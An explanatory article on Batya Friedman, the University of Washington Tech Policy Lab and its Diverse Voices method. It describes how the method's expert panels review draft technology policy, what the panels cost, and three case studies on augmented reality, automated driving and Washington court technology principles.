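# Batya Friedman, the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab and the Diverse Voices Method

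## Friedman and the founding of the Tech Policy Lab

Batya Friedman is an information scientist and professor emerita at the University of Washington. She is best known for value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that takes account of human values throughout the design process. In 2013 she founded the university's Tech Policy Lab with Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher. The lab studies new technologies and advises policymakers on them. It produced Diverse Voices, a method in which small groups of people from under-represented communities criticise a draft technology policy document before publication. Friedman developed the method with Lassana Magassa and Meg Young, two researchers at the lab, drawing on ideas she had worked out over the previous two decades.

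### Value sensitive design

Friedman's early work, with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, was on bias. In the early 1990s they began to study how computer systems come to treat some people unfairly, and they published their analysis in a 1996 paper. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *What Are We Building, and Why?* (2023), Friedman recalled that they were nearly alone in the field at the time and that other researchers were slow to cite the paper. The paper sorts bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias is already present in society, as with redlining (the refusal of loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods), and programmers carry it over into software. Technical bias comes from an engineering choice that looks harmless on its own. Emergent bias appears when people take a system that worked tolerably in one setting and use it with a different population.

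Friedman illustrates a harmless-looking choice with a database of patients who need organs. An engineer stores the names alphabetically and has the screen show the top of the list. People tend to stop looking once they find a match, so a patient whose surname begins with A does better than one whose surname begins with Z.

That patient never touches the database, which makes them an indirect stakeholder in the terms of value sensitive design. Direct stakeholders interact with a system, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, give the example of a phone app for bus passengers, where the drivers turned out to be important indirect stakeholders. The same person can hold both roles. In a study of apps that let parents monitor their teenagers by phone, the researchers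 first asked participants to imagine being the parent of a teenager who uses the app, and then to imagine that the app belonged to the parent of their teenager's friend.

Friedman and her co-authors use "value" to mean "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. Researchers working in this style move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical work. In conceptual work, they consider what a value such as privacy means and whose privacy is at issue. In empirical work, they interview, survey or observe the people concerned. In technical work, they examine how a system's features support or hinder a value.

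Because indirect effects spread a long way, almost anybody might count as a stakeholder in a widely used product. Friedman and colleagues respond to this difficulty by asking designers to explain why they include some groups in the process and leave out others. This requirement offers less help in choosing the groups, so two teams could both follow the approach faithfully and produce different lists.

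### Policy as something people design

Friedman's approach treats law and policy as things a designer can change, under the heading of "co-evolution of technology and social structure", whereas most engineers treat them as fixed. Friedman and colleagues describe a project at a large software company that wanted its staff to share code and answer one another's questions, but employees worried about their reputations. The designers worked on the software, where they considered anonymous posts and feedback on how often colleagues used a contribution, and on management policy, including whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. In another project, with an industry partner, the researchers wrote a legal addendum to an open-source licence so that later versions of a location-aware phone system would keep its privacy protections.

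"We view policy as a form of technology," Friedman told Hendrix. Like other technology, a policy has a purpose, changes what people can do, and can fail people its drafters didn't consider. For example, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which also stopped blind people from adapting digital media into forms they could use. Advocates have had to petition for an exemption every three years. If blind people had reviewed the draft, they might have caught the problem while it was still easy to fix, much as test users catch faults in a prototype.

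Unlike a software bug, a clause that hurts one group may be in the text because its author, or another group, wants it there. Showing the author the harm therefore does not guarantee a change.

### The lab's launch, money and management

The university launched the Tech Policy Lab on 12 September 2013. According to the lab's launch announcement (Tech Policy Lab, 2013), Microsoft provided a founding gift of $1.7 million, and the lab was to work on issues such as cybersecurity, consumer privacy, online censorship and wearable technology. Calo came from the School of Law, Kohno from Computer Science and Engineering, and Friedman from the Information School. Friedman said that "technology shoots ahead often leaving a huge policy vacuum", and that policymakers then run to catch up. She applied the vocabulary of her design research to government, asking how to "co-evolve" technology and policy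 so that the vacuum does not open.

The same announcement stated that the lab would accept corporate money only as unrestricted gifts, with no contract and no promised products or results. This mattered because the group planned to study privacy and "big data" with a gift from a large technology company. The terms prevent a donor from ordering a finding, but no funding rule could exclude the possibility that researchers might hesitate to criticise a company whose next gift they hope for. The Tech Policy Lab still states the policy on its website, where it lists Microsoft and Qualcomm among its funders, alongside the City of Seattle, the National Science Foundation and several charitable foundations.

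Accounts differ on who led the lab when it was founded in 2013. The university's announcement named Calo, Kohno and Friedman as the three founding directors, and a notice from UW Computer Science & Engineering, *UW Tech Policy Lab launched*, called them co-directors. Microsoft's announcement called Calo the lab's "first director" and the other two associate directors, and added that they would rotate through the leadership. These versions are compatible if the founders meant to take turns as the formal head of a partnership. The lab's later *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025) describes leadership as "co-equal across three distinct disciplines".

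The co-directors set the research and teaching agenda together and stay closely involved in every project, while a few faculty associates from fields such as linguistics and urban planning lead teams of staff and students. The three founders deliberately kept the lab small. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024), Friedman explained that many research centres measure success by headcount and budget, but the founders preferred to keep their "hands in the dirt" rather than become administrators for a larger group.

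### Friedman's other work at the lab

The partnership produced its first tool, the Security Cards, in the year of the launch. Friedman made them with Kohno and the computer scientist Tamara Denning. The cards are a deck of prompts for working out how somebody might attack a computer system. They cover an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and the human impact of an attack. Friedman's approach is easiest to see in the human impact cards, which shift attention from the system to the people an attack would harm. The Value Sensitive Design Lab, Friedman's other research group at the university, reports in *About VSD* that product designers, engineering undergraduates and middle school pupils have used the cards.

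Friedman had a practical reason for using a deck of cards. Engineers would tell her that they were not moral philosophers and did not have much time. As she recounts in the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), she therefore had to give them something they could use quickly and with confidence, which would lead to better, though not perfect, systems. Her motto is "progress, not perfection". Diverse Voices similarly gives up completeness for speed and low cost.

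Data statements, which Friedman devised with the linguist Emily Bender, are written descriptions that accompany the large collections of text or speech from which language software learns. Developers often know little about whose language is in these collections. Under Bender and Friedman's original 2018 scheme, a data statement describes why the compilers chose the texts, which variety of the language they contain, who the speakers or writers were, who labelled the material, and in what situation people produced it. According to the Tech Policy Lab, a developer with this information can better judge how far experimental results will generalise, where it is appropriate to deploy the software, and what biases it may have picked up.

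The interview with Hendrix includes an example from Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist who grew up speaking Turkish and Bulgarian. Around 2015, she noticed that translation systems turned the gender-neutral Turkish pronoun "o" into "he" when the sentence was about a doctor and "she" when it was about a nurse. She traced such patterns to the text the systems had learned from. A data statement would have given the developers more information about the people behind the text, and so about where to look for problems, though it would not have removed the pattern.

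The scheme has changed with use. The lab held a workshop at a language-resources conference in 2020. A second version followed in 2021, with a guide by Bender, Friedman and Angelina McMillan-Major, then a linguistics student at the university. Version 3 appeared in 2024.

Friedman's part in the lab's work on culture and AI is harder to separate from that of her colleagues. In August 2018 the lab brought together experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas for three days to discuss what it would mean for AI to respond to different cultures. The lab's *Global Summit* (2018) describes how participants wrote stories about AI set in their own cultures, then worked on them as a group, looking at the technical, cultural and policy sides of each. Three invited artists illustrated the stories. The account doesn't credit any individual organiser, so Friedman's role at the meeting is known only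 from her position as one of the lab's three co-directors.

Friedman, Calo and three colleagues edited the book that followed, *Telling Stories*, which contains 19 short stories by authors from countries including Brazil, India, Rwanda and Chile. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *These tales of AI and its effects on future life* (2021), Friedman led the editorial team with Calo and Kohno. She also wrote one of the stories, "What Justice". In 2023 she told Hendrix of a related concern about language models, which she considered separate from bias. When people everywhere rely on a few systems for everyday tasks, she said, those systems begin to shape their language and then their thought, and over generations other ways of thinking may disappear.

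### The lab after Friedman

Friedman had planned her retirement for several years, and Caliskan became co-director on 1 January 2024. Before they worked together, Caliskan had looked for research that might explain the translations, and the only relevant work she found at first was Friedman's from 1996. Friedman was to stay on as a co-director and mentor until the end of that summer, but the Tech Policy Lab's *Article highlights success of 'Diverse Voices' impacting court system* (2024) was already calling her "Co-Director Emeritus" in July.

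In late 2026 the lab has three co-directors, Calo, Caliskan and Kohno, and Alex Bolton is executive director. The Tech Policy Lab (2026) used the co-director title for Calo and Caliskan in its September news, for Kohno on 29 September and for Calo again in November. Kohno holds the title although he no longer works at the University of Washington. Georgetown University's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown* gives 1 August as his first day in a new chair there, and a later Georgetown University notice places the move in 2025. The lab's website still lists him as a professor in the University of Washington's computer science school, but it also describes Friedman as a serving professor, so the dated news items are better evidence. They show that Kohno has kept the title, but they don't explain how the lab, which was built on one director from each of three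 Washington schools, now divides the work.

### Who wrote Diverse Voices

The publications on Diverse Voices present it as shared work rather than as Friedman's own method. The lab developed it in 2015, the year in which Friedman, Magassa, Calo, Kohno and others also wrote the lab's paper on augmented reality. The how-to guide, *Diverse Voices*, came out in August 2017 and lists Magassa, Young and Friedman, in that order. The 2019 journal article lists Young, Magassa and Friedman. In *Toward Inclusive Tech Policy Design* (2019), the lab announced the article as the research of Young and Magassa "with Co-Director Batya Friedman". A 2024 article on the use of the method for Washington State's court technology principles lists Magassa first and Friedman second.

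Friedman is thus the senior co-author throughout, and the two researchers from her own school took turns as lead author. Her most distinctive contribution is the framework, which includes the idea that policy is designed and the practice of looking for people affected by a technology they never use. She has since made Diverse Voices part of that framework. The 2017 survey covered 14 value sensitive design methods, not including Diverse Voices. The second edition of her textbook with David Hendry, which the Value Sensitive Design Lab announced in 2026, has 22. The additions include Diverse Voices, data statements and the Security Cards, and technology policy now appears as a separate field of application.

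## How a Diverse Voices panel works

Friedman, Magassa and Young designed Diverse Voices to catch faults like the one in the 1998 US copyright law, whose drafters overlooked blind readers. In their other example, Facebook changed its "authentic identity" policy in 2014 to require real names, and it disabled accounts that it believed broke the rule. Some of the people affected were transgender, and others used pseudonyms because they were political dissidents or had survived domestic abuse.

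The method applies to tech policy documents, meaning white papers, strategies and sets of principles that inform or advise policymakers about a technology. Policymakers draw on these documents when they analyse a problem and eventually legislate, so a careless definition in a white paper can end up in a statute. Governments do consult the public, but usually early and in an open-ended way, and the people who later write the document often weaken or omit what the public said.

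The problem persists. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of 18 US state committees on AI. New Jersey's committee wrote that the state should prioritise underserved communities, yet 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed it came from industry and only three from civic groups. The researchers suggest Diverse Voices as one remedy, though four of the six work at the University of Washington, where the method began.

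### Lived experience as expertise

Friedman and her co-authors believe good technology policy needs technical experts, who know what a technology can do, policy experts, who know the existing law, and experiential experts, who live the experience in question or are closely associated with people who do, such as relatives or advocates. Technical and policy experts have traditionally framed the debate and written the text. Friedman and her co-authors assume that a blind reader, for example, knows something about digital locks that the drafters of a copyright law need to learn, whereas public consultations tend to treat everyone except technical and policy experts as laypeople in need of education.

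The method's developers acknowledge a debt to feminist standpoint theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the theory's main claim is that the social position of women and other groups without privilege can give them a better starting point for some kinds of knowledge, including knowledge about the people who hold power. The philosopher Sandra Harding, whom the developers cite, argued that research starting from women's lives would give "less partial and distorted accounts". In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she treats this as part of a long argument among feminists about what objectivity is and whether anyone can attain it.

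*Why Standpoint Matters* traces standpoint theory to the idea that social and material conditions shape what people know, and doubts that any proponent has held that members of a disadvantaged group are automatically right. A facilitator can therefore expect someone who has been in prison to notice things that a law professor would miss, but still has to weigh what that person says. The theory gives less support for including relatives and advocates, who know a great deal about a situation without being in it. A panel needs only one member with lived experience, so the other two members of a three-person panel can be relatives or advocates.

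### From draft to revised document

Facilitators, ideally two, run the whole exercise. They begin by choosing a draft polished enough for public comment but still unpublished, with an author willing to change it. They may remove technical footnotes or adapt the text to the panelists' age and reading level. They may also make the draft look rougher than it is, because people criticise unfinished-looking work more readily.

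Next they list the direct and indirect stakeholders by imagining how people might use the technology over time. The list is always longer than the budget allows, so the facilitators choose at least three groups from it, favouring those that face serious harm and are unlikely to have another formal voice in policymaking. When the authors tested a paper on automated driving, they passed over older people and fleet drivers because advocacy groups already represented both. As elsewhere in value sensitive design, facilitators must explain their choice, but the authors prescribe no ethical theory for making it.

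Each group has its own panel of at least three people, who should differ in things like age and background. If belonging to the group carries a stigma, a community organisation can help with introductions. Panelists receive the draft at least two weeks before they meet.

The meeting lasts 90 minutes. Panelists introduce themselves and explain their connection to the group. The facilitators remind them that the aim is to improve the exact wording policymakers will read. Short video clips and magazine cartoons then show the technology in everyday or near-future scenes, so people who have never come across it can join in. The facilitators ask for first impressions, such as what seems worrying or hopeful for the group.

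The panel spends the remaining hour or so going through the draft section by section. The facilitators ask what is missing and what isn't working. A typical question is "What mistakes could policymakers make because of how this document is currently worded?" The facilitators keep their own opinions to themselves, discourage panelists from censoring themselves, and accept both written and spoken comments.

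Afterwards, the facilitators read through a verbatim transcript and mark every passage that relates to the document. They group similar quotations under a short label, then group the labels into broader themes. For example, one panelist said of a policy, "This was very punitive, and it wasn't incentive based." The facilitators grouped this with related remarks under the label "Punitive strategies", which supported the theme that the legal strategies the author recommended would have a disparate impact on people with extremely low incomes.

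The author receives the results in a synthesis memo, which gives each insight a title, a summary, supporting quotations and the page numbers of the relevant passages. The facilitators analyse each panel separately, so a concern that several groups share may not stand out. The panelists receive the revised document before publication and can report any remaining concerns, which the facilitators pass on to the author.

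### What three panels cost

A panel takes an estimated 40 hours of each facilitator's time, mostly for recruitment and synthesis. With two facilitators, that is 80 hours per panel, or 240 hours for the recommended minimum of three panels. Each panelist spends about six hours reading and attending, so nine panelists spend about 54 hours in total.

Panelists' pay is a small expense. Panelists received nothing in the first test and $150 each in the second, or about $25 an hour. At that rate, a panel of nine would cost $1,350. The facilitators' 240 hours equal six weeks of work for one full-time employee. Recruitment time is hard to predict. In the first two tests it took 20 to 50 hours per panel, and people with experience of prison took the longest to find.

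The method requires little time and effort from authors and panelists because others do most of the work. At the Tech Policy Lab, research staff did it with outside support, and Magassa and colleagues credit the Hewlett Foundation and Microsoft with funding the how-to guide. A small agency would have to find the staff hours itself. Magassa and colleagues expect facilitators to need less time as they gain experience and build relationships with communities.

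### The debt to usability testing

The authors deliberately kept the cost low. They modelled the procedure on discount evaluation, a cheap, quick review in which a few evaluators aim to find many but not all of the faults in a draft design. They drew in particular on heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators compare a software design with a list of recognised usability principles. In Diverse Voices, the policy author takes the place of the software developer, and the experiential experts take the place of the evaluators. Instead of using a checklist, panelists judge the draft by how it would affect people in their group.

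Small teams of evaluators work because different people notice different things. In four experiments reported in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990), individual evaluators caught only 20 to 51 per cent of the faults in a design. Nielsen's *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation* describes a test in which 19 people looked for 16 faults in a telephone banking system. Some of the hardest faults to find were caught only by evaluators who found little else. If the same holds for policy, consulting only the most knowledgeable advocate would be a poor substitute for a panel.

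Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, worked out how quickly extra evaluators help. Suppose that one evaluator has a probability λ of finding the average fault, and so a probability 1 − λ of missing it. If i evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − λ)^i. In a design with N faults, the number that at least one evaluator finds is therefore:

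Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

They fitted this curve to eleven evaluation studies and obtained values of λ from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31. The formula gives these shares of faults found:

| Value of λ | One evaluator | Three evaluators | Five evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (lowest) | 12% | 32% | 47% |
| 0.31 (mean) | 31% | 67% | 84% |
| 0.58 (highest) | 58% | 93% | 99% |

A panel of three may not find two-thirds of what is wrong with a policy for its group. The method's developers have not measured λ for panels, and they call for research on how large a panel should be. Nielsen and Landauer suggest that faults may be harder to find in a polished design than in a rough one, and they cite evidence that evaluators are worse at noticing missing features on paper than in a working prototype. Both difficulties may apply to a Diverse Voices panel, which reads a polished document on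 paper, partly to find what it leaves out.

The formula also assumes that evaluators work independently. In heuristic evaluation, they inspect the design alone and talk only afterwards. Panelists read alone but give most of their comments in a group, where one person's remark may prompt another's or steer everyone towards the same topic. A panel could therefore find more or fewer problems than the formula predicts.

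An average λ can also be misleading if some faults are obvious and others obscure. Suppose each reader has a 60 per cent chance of noticing any one of half the faults in a draft, but only a 2 per cent chance of noticing any one of the rest. The average is still 0.31, but five readers would find about 54 per cent of the faults instead of 84 per cent, because they would keep finding the same obvious ones.

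Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, adds that the formula holds only for comparable users. For a product with three or more distinct groups of users, he recommends testing three people from each, which matches the Diverse Voices minimum. He reasons that even very different users run into many of the same faults, so testing one group reveals some of the faults that affect the others. Diverse Voices facilitators can rely less on this overlap, because they choose groups that they expect to have concerns others would miss.

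Small numbers also make more sense when testing is repeated. Nielsen prefers three tests with five users to one test with fifteen, because designers can fix the first problems and then look for more. Diverse Voices has one round of panels, and then individual panelists read the revision.

Facilitators could roughly estimate λ by having panelists list faults separately before the discussion. Nielsen and Landauer show that λ equals 2 minus Found(2) divided by Found(1). If panelists listed ten faults each on average, and any two listed 17 different faults between them, λ would be 0.3 and the draft would contain about 33 faults. With only three people the estimate would be very uncertain, and someone would have to decide when two complaints describe the same fault.

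### Small panels and powerful facilitators

Three to six people cannot represent all women or everyone on a low income. Magassa and colleagues accept this and do not present the method as fully representative. A larger panel would bring in more views but leave each member less time to speak. A second panel for the same group would take another 80 facilitator hours.

How much this matters depends on how the author uses the comments. One blind reader can show that a ban on breaking digital locks would stop her from using a book. But three people cannot show how common an opinion is, or settle a question that divides their group, such as how much privacy to give up for safety. One panel is too little evidence for an author to report the view of "women". Migineishvili and colleagues likewise caution that participatory methods do not replace democratic processes.

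The facilitators' influence deserves closer attention than the size of the panel. They choose the groups, panelists, clips and venue, and decide which themes reach the author. The method's authors concede that a facilitator may have blind spots or misinterpret what panelists mean. In the coding example, a panelist called a policy "punitive", and the facilitators turned this and similar remarks into a finding of "disparate impact", a term they chose from discrimination law. That may be a fair reading and is probably more persuasive to a legal scholar.

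Some evidence suggests that panelists can overrule facilitators. One early panel contradicted an assumption that its facilitators shared with the draft's writers, and the facilitators reported the disagreement. If facilitators misread what panelists said, the mistake is harder to catch, because the published procedure does not include having panelists check the memo. The method's developers suggest involving panelists in the analysis but worry about the extra time and training. Asking panelists to correct a draft memo would take less of both.

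### Late advice from a distance

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US government's Model Cities programme, set out the classic case against consultation of this kind. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight forms of participation by the power they give citizens. They range from officials manipulating people or trying to "cure" them to citizens sharing or holding control. Consultation falls in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism. She wrote that consultation alone "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". She also warned that people who receive information late in planning have little chance to influence the result.

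Recent writers make similar complaints about AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places one-off consultations in the same tokenistic middle and calls for participation earlier, when officials set the agenda and the criteria for success. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), most participatory efforts come after developers have made the core decisions. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing" and holds that participation as justice must be genuine and long term. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) contrasts one-off focus groups with lasting relationships in which communities help decide whether to build a system at all. A single 90-minute panel is much closer to a focus group than to such a relationship.

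The method's authors reply that they support engagement at every stage. They chose the late stage because few methods served it, and because people can check the effect of comments on specific wording by comparing the draft with the final version. This is a good defence of late panels as an addition to earlier consultation, but a weak one if they are the only consultation. Panelists can question a document's premise, but an author with a finished draft is more likely to correct a definition than to abandon the argument. Community partners in a later AI project asked to be involved earlier.

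Arnstein's cases suggest that the outcome of a consultation depends largely on who is listening. At a meeting in New Haven, residents demanded to know why they had had no part in drawing up a grant proposal, and officials called for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Diverse Voices facilitators try to get a result like Denver's by choosing an author who is open to change. This saves panelists from wasting their time, but it leaves out the documents whose authors are least inclined to listen.

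Even a willing author never meets the panel. The method's developers recognise that the memo may not convey how strongly people feel, and that an author who doesn't understand a comment cannot ask about it. But panelists may speak more freely when the author is absent, and further meetings would exclude people with little time. For heuristic evaluation, Nielsen suggests an optional debriefing at the end, where evaluators and designers discuss possible fixes. A similar step might help here. Panelists who wanted to could meet the author after giving their first reactions in private.

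Panelists can check whether the author used their advice only by reading the revised document, and the author may not revise it. When the automated driving paper's author left it unchanged, his panelists received no further correspondence. Friedman and her co-authors have since raised the idea of requiring authors to either improve a document in response to a panel or give a compelling reason for leaving it alone. Authors would still make the decision, but panelists would learn why an author had not taken their advice.

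## Three policy documents tested: augmented reality, automated driving and court technology

The lab first tried Diverse Voices on a white paper by its own members, then on a law professor's strategy for automated driving, and later on the principles that guide technology in Washington State's courts. The panels found significant faults in all three documents. Two sets of authors revised theirs in response, but the law professor left his unchanged.

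These people sat on the panels for the first two documents:

| Document | Group | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality | People with disabilities | A blind developer of assistive technology; a researcher whose parents were both deaf; a specialist in local technology and accessibility |
| Augmented reality | Currently or formerly incarcerated people | A former prisoner who worked as an advocate for incarcerated fathers; a prison teacher whose parent had been in prison; a family lawyer for people in prison |
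| Augmented reality | Women | A scientist; the director of a group that encourages girls to learn technology skills; an employee of a technology startup |
| Automated driving | Young people | A 16-year-old active in state politics; an educator; a parent who worked for an education foundation |
| Automated driving | Non-drivers | A cyclist who had not owned a car for eight years; a recent arrival in the United States who used public transport and a bicycle; a transport advocate who had sold her car ten years earlier |
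| Automated driving | Extremely low-income people | A mother of two who had struggled to find work because of a felony conviction; a person who grew up in poverty and was still short of money; the vice-president of a housing and job-training organisation; the head of a group that offers homeless people free showers and laundry |

### Augmented reality

Augmented reality systems add digital information to a person's surroundings, for example by showing directions in a pair of glasses. The Tech Policy Lab's *Augmented Reality* (2015) is a primer on the legal questions these systems raise, such as whether wearers may record strangers and who is liable when a display distracts a driver.

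According to the University of Washington Information School's *Life, enhanced* (2016), Calo was the paper's lead author and Magassa organised the panels. Magassa therefore recruited critics of a text he was helping to write, and Friedman helped create both the paper and the method. The case is a fair test of the procedure, but it provides little evidence of whether an author not involved in developing the method would listen to the panels.

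The disability panel objected mainly to the definition of augmented reality. It followed common technical usage, in which a system overlays information on the user's "usual perception of the world". The panelists pointed out that a blind person may have no sight for the system to add to. A headset that recognises the surroundings and gives that person audio cues partly substitutes for a missing sense. One panelist recommended rewriting the definition to cover this use.

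The change matters because lawmakers are more willing to ban a luxury than a necessity. If augmented reality is defined only as adding to ordinary senses, a government could order devices to switch off in public toilets to protect privacy. A panelist gave this example and noted that someone with low vision might be using the device to find their way around the room. If the definition includes replacing a sense, lawmakers have a reason to write an exemption, and users have a better basis for arguing that the device is assistive technology, which could bring entitlements under laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act.

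Calo later told the method's developers that the authors "re-conceived" the definition because of this conversation. The published summary describes augmented reality as working "by supplementing or replacing human senses". A later passage explains that disabled people may come to rely on a device's signals, so a sudden interruption could be dangerous, and asks readers to remember this when they consider "rules and possible exceptions".

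However, the paper's list of six defining features still includes, word for word, the sentence about the user's "usual perception" that the panel had criticised. A legislator who copied that list into a bill would include the old definition. The paper also does not discuss the Americans with Disabilities Act, so readers have to make the connection to disability law themselves.

The incarceration panel worried that police would wear devices that showed a background check on anyone in view. The panelists feared this would prolong people's punishment after their release and subject low-income and minority communities to more surveillance than others. They also suggested using the technology to bring teaching into prisons. The authors make similar points in the published paper, warning that landlords and employers might see a person's arrest record and suggesting that incarcerated young people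 could get hands-on training without expensive tools. Calo said the authors had planned to use teaching Stanford quarterbacks to pick receivers as an example, and that the panels gave them "much more powerful examples".

The women's panel thought augmented reality could make women more secure, contrary to what its facilitators had expected. The facilitators had chosen women as a group partly because they expected women to feel exposed in public, and the draft had warned that bystanders might feel watched. But a woman who gets directions through her glasses can keep her hands free and her eyes on the street, and doesn't look lost. Panelists also saw the technology as a way to record abuse discreetly, and wanted rules to stop police and lawyers from discrediting the recordings.

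Calo said the authors responded by balancing the privacy concern with these benefits. The published paper notes that users could record their surroundings and get information "while keeping alert and not looking down", but does not mention women specifically. All three panelists worked in science or technology or promoted it, which may have made them more enthusiastic than other women. They also spoke mainly as users. A woman may be glad to have a hidden camera herself and still dislike being filmed by a stranger's, so the panel complicated the original concern but did not disprove it.

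None of the panelists raised further concerns about the revised paper.

### The missing panel on race

In July 2016, less than a year after the paper came out, millions of people began playing Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players outdoors to find virtual creatures. Calo realised that the paper had missed one of the problems the game caused. Many young men of colour were uncomfortable playing, because they had to go to unfamiliar places, possibly at night, and point a device around. "We didn't anticipate that," he told the method's developers. He suggested that facilitators consider running a panel on race every time, since so many technologies have racial effects once people use them.

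The incarceration panel did discuss the surveillance of minority communities, and the published paper mentions that displaying information about people could lead to racial profiling. Both concerns are about people observed with the technology, whereas in Pokémon Go the person at risk was the player, whose behaviour might look suspicious to others.

The Tech Policy Lab's first response to the game, *PokemonGO and Policy for Augmented Reality Applications* (2016), did not identify this problem either. It covers the legal nuisance that the game's developers might have created and repeats the paper's general warning about discrimination, but does not mention race.

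A panel on race might have caught the problem in 2015. Its members would have had to imagine the game, but the women's panel had thought carefully about what it would be like to walk through a city with such a device. But a permanent panel would require facilitators to find extra hours or drop another group. None of the later court project's four panels was specifically about race.

### Automated driving

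For the second test, the lab used a draft by an outside author, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina. *How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving* is a strategy that Smith's website, Newly Possible, describes as a set of nearly 50 steps. It is separate from *Driverless Seattle*, which the Tech Policy Lab published in 2017. The panelists had to read a 46-page draft, which a standard readability formula rated as suitable for university students.

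Smith had discussed what a car's data recorders might reveal about adults, but the youth panel thought that teenagers, who are more impulsive, had more to lose if parents or police could see everywhere they went. The panelists expected the consequences to be worst for young people already at risk, whom adults are less willing to forgive. They also asked who would be liable if a car carrying only children caused an accident or if the children came to harm.

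The non-drivers disagreed about safety. One feared that automated cars would make walking and cycling more dangerous. Another, who walked to work and felt that human drivers came close to killing them every week, found cars that did not make those drivers' mistakes appealing. The panel agreed that Smith assumed governments should promote the technology and offered little reason beyond economic benefits. Panelists wanted him to consider the environment and land use as well.

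The extremely low-income panel gave the harshest criticism. Smith had recommended several ways to make conventional cars less attractive, including higher fuel taxes, smaller parking subsidies, stricter enforcement of emissions rules on older vehicles and higher insurance minimums. One panelist took the message to be "we will make your life miserable until you decide to do this". Another remembered getting a ticket decades earlier for a noisy car because he could not afford a muffler, and expected police to enforce the rules selectively against people in old cars.

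A mother on the panel said she couldn't give up her car because she couldn't do the grocery shopping by bus with a two-year-old and a baby. If Smith's proposals became law, she said, she would drive an unregistered and uninsured vehicle. The panel also noted that Smith had said little about how poor people would get access to automated cars. He had mentioned using them for public transport, but the panelists doubted that this would work well, because bus and van drivers help elderly and disabled passengers get on and off.

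Smith replied that driving is too cheap because the price of owning and running a car does not reflect the costs drivers impose on other people, including through crashes. People therefore drive more than they would if they paid the full price, and a policy that raises the price is working as it should. Smith accepted, as he had in the draft, that some of his proposals could hurt some extremely low-income people in the near term. He also agreed that governments had badly neglected support services and other kinds of transport. He called the underpricing of driving and this neglect "two truths" and said his paper was mainly about the first.

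A government could reconcile these positions by making driving more expensive and spending the proceeds on transport for people who can no longer afford to drive. But a government that picks from a list of nearly 50 steps may raise the insurance minimum without funding that transport. The mother's answer is also a problem for Smith's argument on its own terms, since an uninsured driver pays even less of the cost of a crash. Smith had foreseen that some people would drop their insurance but had not considered the social and political side of making transport harder for them to get.

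Smith gave the non-drivers a different answer. He said that whether automated vehicles are good was a topic of "tremendous importance", but one he had explicitly chosen not to address. That is a reasonable limit for an author to set, although it means that the panel's most basic question could not change the text. Neither of his replies deals with the youth panel's points about data and liability, which he could have added without giving up any of his proposals.

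Smith left the document unchanged. Smith (2016) announced the finished paper in *New Article* and summarised its conclusion as a call to expect "more from today's drivers and vehicles". Smith (2017) kept that conclusion in *How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving*, the version published by the *New Mexico Law Review*.

He was nevertheless positive about the experience, saying it had made him more sensitive to other people's perspectives and had taken little of his time. He liked having quotations in the synthesis memo, though he sometimes wanted more context for them. The method's developers concluded that the process would influence his later policy documents, but only those documents could confirm this.

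### Washington State's court technology principles

The third document had more authority than the other two because the Washington State Supreme Court had adopted it in December 2004. It set out principles for using technology in the justice system without making access to justice less equal. According to the Public Sphere Project, the court was the first in the United States to adopt such principles by formal order. The state's Access to Justice Board had spent three and a half years developing them, with help from about 200 people and organisations.

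When a state committee later set out to revise these Access to Justice Technology Principles, it asked the lab for help. Magassa and Friedman ran four panels, with legal professionals, currently or formerly incarcerated people, immigrants and rural residents. *Rural Legal Scholarship* (2024), a Legal Ruralism blog post, quotes at length from Magassa and Friedman's research article about the project.

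Recruitment took 10 hours for the legal professionals, 15 for the incarceration panel, 20 for the immigrants and 30 for the rural residents. The earlier incarceration panel had taken 50 hours, which fits the developers' expectation that the work would get quicker with practice. Magassa and Friedman wanted rural panelists, now the hardest to find, because discussions of court technology tend to centre on cities, while rural people live farther from the courts and may have different digital skills.

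Public librarians helped the facilitators find three people in rural Western Washington, and the facilitators met them in a local library. One was a lawyer who worked in family law, counselling and mediation. Another was the city attorney of a town with fewer than 5,000 people. The third was a legal assistant who also worked as a parenting coach.

These panelists thought the draft paid too much attention to technology and too little to people. They used the term "high-touch" in response to its "high-tech" focus. "People need to be heard to feel justice," one of them said. They feared that rural courts would come to value their human staff less as they adopted more technology, and that the people who used the courts would suffer. The revised principles include a new one on preserving human touch.

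The similar wording suggests that the rural panel strongly influenced the human touch principle, but it was probably not the only source. The Tech Policy Lab credits feedback from all four panels for this principle and for a second new one, on language access. The immigrant panel is the obvious source of the language access principle, but the rural panelists also worried that poor translation services would leave people with inaccurate representation or none.

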